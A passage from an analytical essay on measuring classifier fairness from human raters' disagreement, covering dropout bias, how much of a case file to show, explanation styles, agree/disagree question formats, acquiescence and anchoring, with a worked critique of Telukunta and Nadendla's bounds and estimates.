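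About 4,100 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, each chose between 15 pairs of candidates for the US Senate. With no filler details about the candidates, sharing the worker's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 19.8 points. With up to 35 fillers, the effect never fell below 14.7 points. In a second sample, from a commercial survey panel, the effect of sharing the respondent's view on same-sex marriage fell from 19.0 to 12.2 points with 35 fillers. The same researchers had earlier given people 30 choices in a row, and hardly anyone left. The effect of party was 26 points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth.

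People could safely ignore a candidate's famous relative, but the fillers in a second experiment, on hotel rooms, gave them real reasons for choosing, such as the material of the pillows. There the decline was much steeper:

| Fillers added | Effect of an ocean view on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 points |
| 6 | 14.1 points |
| 18 | 8.2 points |

The effect of having to pay for internet access also fell by more than half, from 30.3 to 13.1 points. Some of this may be sensible, since someone who has learned 18 more things about a room has more reasons for choosing it and will less often decide based on the view. But Bansak and colleagues found much the same decline when people rated each room separately, and this explanation fits that result less well.

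Almost everything in a donor's file may matter, as with the hotel room and unlike the candidate. The file is also harder to judge than the hotel room, because its attributes are less familiar. Studies with patients usually keep the number of attributes low. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, a plan for an international survey, identifies 14 attributes that matter to patients but shows only four in each choice, and notes that health studies typically use four to six.

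### Why payment hides the problem

Paid crowd workers often abandon tasks. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) describes a task in which workers rated the truthfulness of statements on several scales. Of 681 workers, 29 percent completed the task, 52 percent abandoned it and 18 percent failed the quality checks too often. In a similar task described in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), 11 percent of 2,742 workers completed the task, 75 percent abandoned it and 14 percent failed a check.

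The rate of abandonment in *In Crowd Veritas* was 18 percent higher than in an earlier task with fewer questions. The paper suggests that two extra questionnaires and one extra scale overwhelmed people or bored them sooner. That may be right, but these were separate tasks, and workers were not assigned to them at random. The timing also points to something besides fatigue. Of the workers who abandoned the larger task, 98 percent did so at the first statement, and in the 2021 task 184 workers left right after the opening questionnaire. Many probably looked the job over and decided that it did not pay enough. *Daily Turking* (2021) cites research that found poor pay was the strongest reason for abandoning a task. It also cites evidence that longer instructions put workers off, so a glossary that helps raters understand a donor's file could reduce the number who start.

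A developer may not see that a task's burden drives people away. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019), in *All Those Wasted Hours*, found that abandonment is widespread and that workers are not paid for tasks they do not complete. A paid worker who gets lost halfway through a donor's file therefore has a reason to continue, while an unpaid patient might close the page. When workers do leave, the person who posted the task receives judgements only from those who chose and completed it, as *The impact of task abandonment in crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. A developer with 85 finished questionnaires cannot tell from them whether 90 people started or 300.

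Payment also doesn't guarantee effort. According to *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), workers who find a task too long for its reward often drop out or do lower-quality work. A study can make dropout more visible by making it easy to leave. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) describes a tumour-cell labelling experiment that began with an unpaid three-minute video and a quiz to encourage less motivated workers to leave before the paid work started.

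Patients may leave more or less often than paid crowd workers, so the workers' completion rates are a poor guide to how many patients would stay. A patient on a transplant waiting list has much more reason to care about the questions, and interest was the better predictor of who stayed in Galesic's survey. But a patient may also be ill, tired or upset by the subject.

None of these studies had people judge a classifier. The studies that measured whether people left mostly varied length or pay, while the choice experiments varied how much people had to weigh up but measured the quality of their choices. Telukunta and Nadendla's claim is therefore a plausible inference from general surveys and crowd work, but the size of the effect is unknown. A pilot that compares full and shortened files to detect overload could also measure this effect if the developer kept pay and stated time the same for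 both and counted everyone who opened the task.

### How drop-out changes the disagreement rate

Losing raters makes any estimate less precise, and it biases the estimate if those who leave would have answered differently from those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people start a study in which each judges one refusal by a loan classifier. The half with less schooling disagree with refusals more often and are more likely to leave, but within each half, those who leave would have disagreed as often as those who stay.

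| | Less schooling | More schooling | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would disagree if all answered | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) | 300 (30%) |
| Finish | 250 | 400 | 650 |
| Finish and disagree | 100 (40%) | 80 (20%) | 180 (27.7%) |

The disagreement rate should be 30 percent, but the developer measures 27.7 percent. In general, if s is a person's chance of finishing and d is their chance of disagreeing,

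measured rate − true rate = Cov(s, d) / mean of s,

where Cov(s, d) is the covariance, which is negative when the people most likely to disagree are the least likely to finish. Here it is −0.015 and the mean of s is 0.65, which gives −2.3 points. Heavy drop-out does no harm on average if it is unrelated to people's opinions. In this example more than a third of the raters leave, in a clearly selective way, and the rate still moves by little more than two points.

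The error can matter more when the developer compares groups. Suppose the figures in the table are for refusals of women, and that both halves of the raters disagree with 20 percent of refusals of men. The true difference in disagreement rates is 10 points, but the measured difference is 7.7, so drop-out makes the difference look almost a quarter smaller than it is. If drop-out had lowered both rates by the same number of points, the measured difference would still be 10.

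A developer who asked about schooling at the start can correct for this by giving each half its original weight, which brings the rate back to 30 percent. But this assumes that people who left would have disagreed as often as people with the same schooling who stayed. If the 250 less-schooled people who stayed disagreed 30 percent of the time and the 250 who left would have disagreed 50 percent of the time, the weighted rate would be only 25 percent.

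The evidence that drop-out works this way is mixed. Education had no significant effect on who left Galesic's survey, although drop-out differed by education in an hour-long online survey about family life in Germany, Croatia and Portugal. Galesic also compared how people who left and people who stayed answered 173 questions. In the 10- and 20-minute groups, their answers differed significantly on about 5 percent of the questions, which is what chance alone would produce. The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a fairness rule less well disliked it slightly less. If such people also object to fewer decisions, losing them would raise the measured disagreement rate.

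Persuading everyone to stay could make the estimate worse. Suppose the developer pays enough to keep all 350 people who would have left, but they are still overloaded and click "agree" every time. The developer then has 1,000 complete answers and 180 disagreements, a rate of 18 percent. If the 350 people answer at random instead, about half of them will disagree and the rate will be 35.5 percent. Either error is larger than the error from letting them leave. Weighting by schooling can't remove it, because both halves of the sample contain a mix of careless and real answers.

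## Choosing what to show about each decision

Paying overloaded raters to stay does little good if they then guess. A developer can instead make each case easier to judge, most obviously by showing less information about it. The developer has to decide how many attributes to show, in what form, and whether to explain the classifier's decision. In some experiments, people made usable judgements from a handful of facts, but leaving out a relevant fact can make a sound decision look unfair.

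### Predicting new crimes from seven facts

Telukunta and Nadendla reused data from the best-known experiment with short descriptions, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018). Dressel and Farid randomly selected 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data, divided them into 20 sets of 50 and recruited 400 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker read about the defendants in one set and predicted, yes or no, whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts: age, sex, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor, and the numbers of adult crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanors on the defendant's record.

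The average worker was right 62 percent of the time. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67 percent of the time. COMPAS, which uses 137 variables, was right 65.2 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also found that two variables, age and number of prior convictions, were enough to match COMPAS's accuracy.

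Matching COMPAS is a modest standard. About 48 percent of these defendants had a new arrest, so anyone who answered "no" every time would have been right 52 percent of the time. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) shows that individual workers' accuracy ranged from 38 to 80 percent. He then treated the share of workers who predicted a new crime as a probability, and found that it was too often close to 0 or 100 percent. Statistical models using the same seven facts gave more reliable probabilities. So if 18 of 20 raters object to a decision, a developer can't conclude that it has a 90 percent chance of being wrong.

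The crowd's majority vote and COMPAS gave different predictions for about 308 of the 1,000 defendants. Because there were only two possible predictions, one of them had to be right in each of these cases. The accuracy figures imply that the crowd was right in about 163 and COMPAS in about 145, so the crowd was right only slightly more than half the time when they disagreed.

### What helped the workers

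Several researchers who study risk assessment objected that the experiment made the task unusually easy. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that nearly every fact in the descriptions predicts reoffending, whereas a real file also contains much irrelevant or misleading information. The workers learned after each answer whether it was right, so they could work out which facts mattered. They also earned $1 for taking part and another $5 if they were right more than 65 percent of the time, which may have led some to look up the best predictors. Dressel and Farid disagreed that the feedback made their test unrealistic. They told Scientific American that people who make such predictions in real life have more expertise than their workers did.

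Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested some of these objections with 645 workers. Under conditions close to the original, workers scored 64 percent and COMPAS 65 percent. Workers without feedback scored 62 percent, so feedback does not explain much of the original result. Feedback mattered far more for predictions of violent crime, for which only 11 percent of the defendants had a new arrest. COMPAS scored 89 percent on these, workers with feedback 83 percent and workers without it 60 percent. The researchers had repeatedly told everyone how rare such arrests were, but workers without feedback still predicted too many and would have done much better by always answering "no".

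Lin and colleagues also varied how much people saw, using two groups of offenders with more detailed records. Some workers saw an offender's age, sex and number of past arrests, while others saw age, sex and a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as employment or drinking. The longer descriptions made little difference to how well people predicted, but the extra facts helped a statistical model rank offenders by risk. In one group, 58 percent of the offenders who later returned to prison were in the half that people with the longer descriptions judged riskiest, which is barely better than chance. The model's riskiest half contained 80 percent of them.

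These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to shorten a file, since people who saw three facts did about as well as people who saw twelve. But in both versions, someone who knew what predicts reoffending had chosen the facts. In a feedback study, the developer also usually can't tell raters whether they were right.

### How many attributes, and in what form

Many feedback studies ask for opinions. Factorial surveys are closer to that task than prediction tasks are, because predictions have right answers. They work like choice experiments, except that people rate each invented case instead of choosing between two.

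In *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples*, Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues (2011) asked 1,634 German adults whether fictional employees earned too little, too much or a fair amount. They randomly assigned people to see five, eight or 12 attributes of each employee and to rate 10, 20 or 30 employees. They measured inconsistency by how far a person's ratings were from those predicted by the employees' attributes. People who saw 12 attributes were significantly less consistent than those who saw five, but only when rating 30 employees. In that condition, people with the least schooling were also less consistent than the rest. Age made no difference, although older people generally took longer to read. Only 17 people dropped out during the ratings.

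Even the modest decline with 12 attributes may overstate the problem, because the researchers calculated inconsistency from only the five attributes that everyone saw. If someone who saw 12 considered the other seven, for example by allowing for an employee's poor health, the measure would count some of that as inconsistency.

People can be consistent while ignoring most of what they see. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig found in *Komplexität von Vignetten, Lerneffekte und Plausibilität* that people considered fewer attributes when cases were complex or implausible, but judged them just as consistently. For example, a patient who judges kidneys only by the donor's age will give very consistent answers. To find out whether raters use an attribute, a developer has to vary it and see whether their answers change.

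There is less evidence on format. In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) gave 408 students the same kind of question about earnings, with eight attributes shown either in a paragraph or in a table. The format had no significant effect on ratings, speed or consistency, but students are used to tables. The same paper describes a study by Shamon and others with a broader German sample. Text again did no worse on speed or consistency, but it produced more missing answers, especially among people with less education. Most of the missing answers came from people who refused the whole task or gave every case the same rating. Among the rest, text led to slightly fewer skipped cases than tables.

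A table therefore seems the safer choice for a general audience, mainly because fewer people give up on it at the start. It also lets the developer shuffle the order of the attributes, which is awkward in a paragraph. Extra wording is a drawback even when it adds no attributes. Rettig and Blom (2024) varied the length of question texts in a survey panel representing the German population and found that text length was closely linked to people's attention. Attention also varied with age and education, so removing inattentive people is likely to bias the remaining sample.

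These studies suggest that most adults can handle five to eight attributes if the subject is familiar and they don't have too many cases to judge. Wages are a familiar subject, since everyone has some idea of what a hairdresser or a doctor should earn. In the 2011 survey, people without a job who answered online were especially inconsistent when given 12 attributes, perhaps because they knew less about wages and had no interviewer to help them. A kidney donor's file is even less familiar, so the limit for patients is probably lower.

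### Ways to shorten a file

The simplest way to shorten a file is to drop attributes that hardly affect the classifier's decisions or how well people can predict the outcome, but these attributes can still matter for fairness. Dressel and Farid told a second group of workers each defendant's race. According to Bansak, that group's majority vote was 66.5 percent accurate, compared with 67.0 percent for the group that wasn't told. Race could therefore be dropped with little effect on accuracy, but a rater who can't see it can't tell when the classifier treats otherwise similar defendants of different races differently.

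A developer can also replace several attributes with one score. The Kidney Donor Profile Index already does this for surgeons, and a patient can learn quickly that lower is better. But a young donor with diabetes and an older donor without it may have the same index. A patient who would accept only one of these kidneys can't express that preference, and a patient who would object to how much weight the index gives age can't see that age is involved. The overall score on the FairAware dashboard has the same drawback.

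Describing a decision's consequences is often better than describing the donor. The patients in Mehrotra's experiment chose between years of expected graft survival and years of waiting, which are what most patients care about. But those years are forecasts, and if the forecasts are too pessimistic for some patients, raters will agree with refusals they would have opposed if they had seen accurate ones.

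Showing a few attributes first and the rest on request lets curious raters see more without burdening the others. But raters who disagree may have read different things, so the developer needs to record what each person opened. People also have to suspect that something is missing before they will look for it, so a patient who has never heard of tissue matching won't open a page about it.

Plain-language labels usually lose less information than other simplifications, and they clearly helped people read the confusion matrices that Shen and colleagues tested. They can still change the meaning. "Re-offended" is easier to read than "had a new arrest within two years", but an arrest doesn't prove a crime. A defendant rating COMPAS might care about that difference, so the longer label is better here.

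### Explanations

All of these methods reduce how much a rater has to read. An explanation of the classifier's decision adds more reading. It is meant to make the decision easier to judge, but it can also change the opinion the developer wants to measure.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared four styles of explanation. They trained their own classifier on the Broward County data, using race, age and criminal history, and recruited 160 workers on Mechanical Turk. For each of six defendants, a worker first predicted whether the defendant would reoffend, then saw the classifier's prediction with one style of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the classifier had made that prediction.

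| Style | What the worker saw |
|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs showing how strongly each attribute counts for or against every defendant |
| Demographic | For each attribute, the share of past defendants in the same category who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | The changes to this defendant's attributes that would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | The share of identical past defendants who had the predicted outcome, or the most similar defendant if none was identical |

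For two of the six defendants, changing only the race would have reversed the prediction. Workers rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with the two styles that focused on the individual defendant, sensitivity and case-based. In a sensitivity explanation, workers might read, for example, that a Black defendant would have had a different prediction if he had been white. The influence style shows that race counts, but workers have to figure out whether it changed the prediction in this case.

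Workers' existing views also affected their ratings. The sensitivity explanation did not lower ratings among the third of workers who considered it fair, or neither fair nor unfair, to use race in predicting crime. Workers who trusted machine learning rated predictions as even fairer when they saw an influence or demographic explanation. Case-based explanations tended to get the lowest ratings, though the differences fell just short of significance. One worker objected that a defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals". This seems a reasonable complaint about the explanation, but the classifier did not decide by comparing defendants this way, so a developer who recorded the rating as feedback on the classifier would be misreading it.

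Every group in the experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether any style made people more or less critical than no explanation would have. Dodge and colleagues also didn't measure workload. The study took 18 minutes on average for six defendants, but that included writing reasons for each rating and completing a closing questionnaire, so it is unclear how much of the time the explanations took. Ghai and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Explainable Active Learning*, a study of people labelling cases to train a classifier. They found that explanations let people give richer feedback, but could add to their workload and draw them towards the classifier's own answer. This pull towards the classifier's answer is a serious problem when measuring disagreement, because it makes raters look more satisfied than they are.

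Explanations don't always influence people. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024), in *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, had 114 people rate whether 20 sentences were racist or misogynistic. People rated each sentence twice, first on its own and then with the words that had influenced the classifier highlighted, a list of the most influential words in its training data, or both. None of these three layouts significantly changed the ratings. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a small one. People may also have repeated their first answer to be consistent.

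They also report that the layouts prompted people to correct the classifier. One person noticed that it had not highlighted a racist phrase. But only four comments concerned the classifier's accuracy, so this benefit is promising but not established.

The results may differ because the tasks differ. Someone judging whether a sentence is racist can see the whole case and probably already has a firm view. In the study by Dodge and colleagues, people judged how the software reached its prediction, which they could learn only from the explanation. A patient judging a kidney decision is in much the same position, so the style of explanation may well affect the patient's answer. Giving all raters the same style at least keeps it from distorting comparisons between them.

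### When the missing fact is the reason

The most serious objection to simplifying a case is that leaving out information can create the disagreement that the feedback is meant to measure. Suppose a man and a woman, both aged 50, have each waited five years for a kidney. Each is offered a kidney with a donor index of 40, and the classifier recommends accepting the man's offer and declining the woman's. If the file shows only age, sex, waiting time and the index, the obvious explanation is that the classifier treats women worse. The full file also shows that the woman has antibodies that would attack the kidney she was offered. Pregnancy can cause such antibodies, so more women than men have them.

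Suppose there are 100 offers to women and 100 to men. Antibodies rule out the transplant for 30 of the women and 10 of the men, and the classifier correctly declines all of these. It also wrongly declines a tenth of the remaining offers in each group. Raters with the full file recognise every correct refusal, while raters with the short file think all 200 offers should be accepted.

| | Women | Men |
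|---|---|---|
| Offers the classifier declines | 37 | 19 |
| Full file: offers raters would accept | 70 | 90 |
| Of these, declined | 7 (10%) | 9 (10%) |
| Short file: offers raters would accept | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, declined | 37 (37%) | 19 (19%) |

With the full file, the classifier wrongly declines the same share of suitable offers in both groups. With the short file, it appears to fail women almost twice as often as men. In general, if h is the share of a group with the hidden reason and m is the share of the remaining offers that the classifier wrongly declines, raters with the short file will see an error rate of h + (1 − h)m. When m is the same for both groups, the false difference between them is

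(h for women − h for men) × (1 − m),

which here is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 points. Recruiting more raters won't reduce it, because they would all be missing the same fact. A hidden reason that is equally common in both groups creates no false difference, although it still makes the classifier look worse than it is.

None of the experiments above compared how raters with short files and raters with full files objected to the same decisions, so we do not know how often this happens. Some people do seem to notice the gaps. Several workers in the study by Dodge and colleagues complained that the classifier's few attributes left out important facts, such as how long ago a defendant's last offence was. Sauer and colleagues noted in 2011 that too little information can itself increase cognitive load, because people have to fill in what is missing. A rater who sees a patient's sex but no medical reason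 has little else to go on, and may fill the gap wrongly.

The best compromise is probably to keep the file short but always include the attribute that mattered most to the decision. In the example, a single line about antibodies would remove the false difference. That line should appear for every patient, including those who have no antibodies. If raters saw it only when it explained a refusal, every declined patient would come with a reason against them and every accepted patient without one, which would encourage raters to agree with the decisions.

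The most important attribute can also be hard to identify. A sensitivity explanation that changes one attribute at a time will find nothing if the woman's antibodies and the donor's age would each have been enough to rule out the kidney. And the attribute must be one the classifier used. If a developer adds a plausible medical reason afterwards, raters will be approving the developer's reasoning instead of the classifier's.

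Another option is to have clinicians remove the refusals that are medically beyond dispute and ask patients about the rest. Raters then don't need to learn immunology, but the results depend partly on the clinicians' judgement, and patients may question some of what clinicians consider settled. Refusals due to antibodies that would destroy the kidney are easy to exclude. Refusals due to age are harder, because clinicians and patients may disagree about how much age should count. It is better to keep these cases and show raters the reason. If a rater still objects after seeing that age decided the case, the developer learns that the objection is to the rule itself rather than the result of a missing fact.

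## Asking only for agreement or disagreement

Telukunta and Nadendla ask little of the rater, who sees a case with its outcome label and says only whether they disagree. Some group fairness measures can be calculated exactly from these answers. When the classifier has three or more labels, others can only be narrowed to a range, and the paper's method of estimating them is unreliable.

### The model

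In the model, a rater has an intrinsic label for every case and truthfully reports whether it matches the outcome label. Agreement therefore reveals the intrinsic label, but disagreement only rules out the outcome label.

For each group, the developer needs two numbers per label. The selection rate S(k) is the share of the group that the classifier gave label k, and the disagreement rate D(k) is the share of those people whose label raters disagree with. The classifier's records already contain S(k), so raters only have to supply D(k).

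Suppose a classifier sorts 100 people from one group into low, medium and high risk, and one rater judges each person.

| Outcome label | People | Raters disagree | Raters agree | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Medium | 30 | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| High | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |

### What the answers measure exactly

Accuracy, with the raters' opinions as the standard, is the share of people on whom raters agree with the classifier:

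accuracy = 1 − the sum of S(k) × D(k) over all labels.

Here that is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 73 percent. The positive predictive value of a label is simpler still, because it is the share of people with that label for whom raters would have chosen the same one:

positive predictive value of k = 1 − D(k).

It is 80 percent for "low", 70 percent for "medium" and 60 percent for "high". Neither formula depends on what the raters would have chosen instead, so an objection to "high" is usable even if the rater doesn't know whether "medium" or "low" would be right.

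The selection rates matter for accuracy if raters see only a sample. A developer might show them 20 people with each label so that there are enough "high" cases to study. At the same disagreement rates, raters would disagree with 4, 6 and 8 of the labels in the three groups, and raw agreement would be 42 out of 60, or 70 percent. Weighting each label by its selection rate brings the figure back to 73 percent.

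To compare two groups, the developer subtracts one group's rate from the other's. Telukunta and Nadendla's formulas subtract the disagreement rates in the same order as the accuracies, although a higher disagreement rate means lower accuracy. The size of the gap is correct, but its sign is reversed, so anyone who relied on the sign would misidentify which group is better served.

### What they leave open

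The true positive rate for "high" is the share of people raters would label high whom the classifier also labelled high. Raters agreed with 12 "high" labels. They disagreed with the low or medium labels given to 19 other people, and may have wanted "high" for some of them. The rate could therefore be as low as 39 percent (12/31), if raters wanted "high" for all 19, or as high as 100 percent, if they wanted it for none.

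Telukunta and Nadendla's lower bound is much looser. They allow for the possibility that raters would call all 80 people labelled low or medium "high", which gives 12/92, or 13 percent. But raters agreed with the classifier on 61 of those 80, so their intrinsic labels for these people are already known. Anyone whom a rater would move to another label must be among the disagreements. This observation is not in the paper, but it tightens the bounds for every label. If a(k) and d(k) are the numbers of agreements and disagreements on label k, the true positive rate for k lies between

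a(k) / (a(k) + disagreements on all other labels)

and 1. The same reasoning limits the false positive rate, which for "high" is the share of people raters would not call high whom the classifier did. It lies between

d(k) / (d(k) + everyone with another label)

and

d(k) / (d(k) + agreements on all other labels).

For "high" these are 8/88 and 8/69.

| Label | True positive rate | Paper's lower bound for it | False positive rate |
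|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70–100% | 44% | 17–23% |
| Medium | 54–100% | 23% | 11–15% |
| High | 39–100% | 13% | 9–12% |

The paper gives the same lower bounds for the false positive rate but sets every upper bound to 100 percent, because Telukunta and Nadendla found upper bounds hard to derive. That upper bound is correct for the true positive rate, but for the false positive rate it discards most of the information in the answers, since the rate for "high" can't exceed 12 percent in this example.

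The difference matters when comparing groups. Suppose a second group of 100 people has 40 labelled low, 30 medium and 30 high, and raters disagree with 8, 9 and 15 of those labels. The false positive rate for "high" is then between 15/85 and 15/68, or 18 to 22 percent. The first group's rate is 9 to 12 percent, so the gap is at least 6 points, whatever labels the raters had in mind. The developer can't show a gap in the true positive rate for "high", because that rate could be 100 percent in both groups.

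With only two labels, a rater who disagrees with one must want the other, so every rate can be calculated exactly rather than bounded. ProPublica's counts illustrate this if we treat the arrests as one rater's opinions. Among the labels given to Black defendants, the rater would agree with 1,369 "higher risk" labels and disagree with 805, and would also disagree with 532 "low risk" labels. The true positive rate is 1,369/(1,369 + 532), or 72 percent, the same as when it is computed directly from the arrests. Telukunta and Nadendla's formula would give only a lower bound of 47 percent.

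### The midpoint estimate

To get a single number, Telukunta and Nadendla calculate the smallest and largest gap between groups that their bounds allow and take the midpoint. Because every upper bound is 1, the ones cancel and the estimate reduces to

(largest lower bound − smallest lower bound) / 2,

where both are taken over all groups and all labels. The paper does not point out this simplification, which reveals a serious problem. The largest and smallest bounds can belong to different labels, so the estimate can report a gap where there is none. If two groups both had exactly the figures in the first table, the largest lower bound for the true positive rate would be 40/90, for "low", and the smallest 12/92, for "high". The estimated gap would be 0.16, or 16 points, between identical groups.

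Both bounds can come from the same group. In ProPublica's data, again using arrests in place of opinions, the largest lower bound is for white defendants labelled low risk and the smallest is for white defendants labelled higher risk. The method therefore estimates a racial gap of 17 points without using any figure for Black defendants. The estimate is fairly close, only by accident, to the actual gap of 21 points, which is the larger of the two labels' gaps, the measure the paper uses.

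The estimate can also be too small. For the two different groups above, the method puts the largest gap in false positive rates at 4 points, although it must be at least 6 given the raters' answers. The lower end of the paper's range around the estimate is a rate minus 1, so it can never be above zero. The range therefore always includes a gap of zero, however strongly raters object to the treatment of one group.

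The paper also bounds a misclassification rate. Of the people raters would give label k, this is the share to whom the classifier gave a different label. It equals 1 minus the true positive rate, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, but Telukunta and Nadendla do not reverse the inequality. In the example, their formula implies that the classifier misses at least 80/92, or 87 percent, of the people raters would call high. With the inequality reversed, their bound shows that it misses at most 87 percent, and the tighter bound lowers this to 19/31, or 61 percent.

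These errors don't affect accuracy or positive predictive value, because neither requires an estimate. For false positive rates, a developer can use the tighter ranges instead.

### The test on existing answers

Telukunta and Nadendla tested the method on the yes-or-no predictions from Dressel and Farid's 400 crowd workers. They recorded a disagreement whenever a worker's prediction differed from COMPAS's. They then compared their estimated gaps by race and gender with the gaps they calculated directly from the workers' predictions.

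| Gap between groups in | Mean error | Other figures reported |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | about 12% | from about 5% to 22% |
| False positive rate | about 17% | at most 30% |
| Misclassification rate | about 15% | |

These errors are in the difference between two rates. ProPublica found a gap of about 20 points in true positive rates, and an error of 12 points would make it hard to tell a gap of that size from a much smaller one, although Telukunta and Nadendla describe the errors as low. The estimates for the first two measures were also close to zero for most workers, so the error was roughly as large as the gap itself. Guessing "no gap" for everyone might have been about as accurate, but the paper does not make that comparison.

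The test couldn't have shown much in any case, because the predictions had only two possible values, so every rate could be calculated exactly without the estimate. The estimate was meant for classifiers with more labels.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile with the formulas. As printed, the formulas give identical estimates for the gaps in true positive rates and misclassification rates, and the actual gaps are identical too, so the mean errors should have been equal. They may have differed because the calculation always subtracted the groups in the same order.

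For some workers, the actual gap fell outside the paper's bounds, most often for misclassification. Telukunta and Nadendla suggest this happens because people depart from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, but that can't be the explanation. The bounds come from counting how often two sets of labels match, so a correct bound would hold even if a worker had answered by tossing a coin. For misclassification, the reversed inequality is a more likely cause. For the other measures, the cause must be in the calculation, perhaps in how it handled workers who saw very few people of one group with a given label.

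The workers never saw COMPAS's labels, although Telukunta and Nadendla openly assume that they did. Nobody in the data therefore looked at a decision and agreed or disagreed with it, which is the kind of feedback Telukunta and Nadendla proposed. The test can't show whether agreeing or disagreeing is less demanding than making a prediction, whether it keeps more people in the study, or whether people give the same opinions in this form. Telukunta and Nadendla planned to collect real disagreement answers from patients and donors, but Telukunta and colleagues collected fairness ratings instead in their later kidney survey.

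### Whether agreeing is easier than choosing

Asking only for agreement or disagreement should be easy for raters because they can object to a decision without choosing a better one. But the true positive rate counts the people whom raters would have labelled "high", so it assumes that raters have chosen a label. If they have, they have already done most of the work, and comparing their label with the classifier's is an extra step.

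Survey researchers have made much the same argument about statements that people agree or disagree with. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) notes that someone asked whether they agree that "my health is excellent" must first judge their health and then work out whether that judgement means "agree" or "disagree". An item-specific question, such as "How would you rate your health?" with answers from "excellent" to "bad", removes the second step. The literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* describes agree/disagree scales as simple to design but demanding to answer.

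Disagreement can also mean opposite things. Saris and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees that their health is "fair" may think it is better or worse than that. Likewise, a rater who disagrees with "medium" in the example may think the rating should be higher or lower.

Researchers compared the two formats in the European Social Survey. In one experiment across 14 countries, people reported how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. One version offered answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". Two others asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that doctors "usually" or "rarely" do so. They measured quality as the share of variation in answers that came from differences in what people thought, rather than from random error or the format.

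| Question about doctors | Item-specific | Agree/disagree, "usually" | Agree/disagree, "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss treatment with the patient | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The item-specific format was far better for the first two questions. The third question did badly in every version, and Saris and colleagues think this is because patients don't know what doctors keep from them.

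These were five-point scales about doctors in general, and it is more natural to agree or disagree with a classifier's decision than with a statement about one's own health. So the results don't show that agreeing or disagreeing with decisions is harder than choosing labels. But given these results, anyone who says it is easier needs to provide evidence, especially when there are only two or three labels to choose from.

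### Agreeing by default

Some people tend to agree with whatever a question puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Saris and colleagues refer to more than 100 studies of it and give three explanations, each with some support. Some people are agreeable by temperament and avoid friction. Others take the statement to be the researcher's view and defer to it, especially if they feel lower in status. Others save effort by looking for reasons why the statement might be true and stopping when they find one, which is called satisficing. All three explanations could apply to a patient reviewing a decision that appears to come from a hospital.

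*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10 percent. If one in ten answers in the example were an automatic "agree", the 27 percent disagreement would fall to about 24 percent. That error is modest if it affects all groups equally, because their ranking stays the same and the gaps between them shrink by a tenth.

Acquiescence is a more serious problem when the groups being compared have different raters. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey answers across Europe, notes that acquiescence is more common among older people and people with less education, and varies between countries. Suppose older patients judge decisions about older patients, younger patients judge decisions about younger ones, and both groups actually object to 30 percent of the decisions. If a fifth of the older raters' answers are automatic agreement but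 only a twentieth of the younger raters' are, the measured objection rates will be 24 and 28.5 percent. Older patients would then appear more satisfied with the classifier than younger ones. Having the same mix of raters judge both groups' cases would avoid this.

A developer can also measure acquiescence by reversing the question, much as Saris and colleagues did with "usually" and "rarely". A random half of the raters answer "Is this decision right?" and the other half answer "Is this decision wrong?" If nobody says "yes" automatically, the two shares of "yes" should add up to 100 percent. If 73 percent say "yes" to the first question and 33 percent to the second, the extra 6 points suggest that 6 percent of raters would say "yes" to either question. Without them, 67 out of every 94 raters, or about 71 percent, agree with the decision. This correction assumes that automatic answers are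 equally common with both wordings.

### Seeing the label first

Reversing the question won't reveal anchoring, in which the displayed label influences the rater's opinion. In the model, the rater has an intrinsic label before seeing the classifier's decision, and seeing the decision doesn't change it. If the decision does change the rater's opinion, the feedback partly compares the classifier with itself.

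The strongest evidence of this comes from a task with no clear right answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Five workers labelled each quote. When workers saw no suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with those of the language model GPT-4 by an average of 40 percent. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen displayed them.

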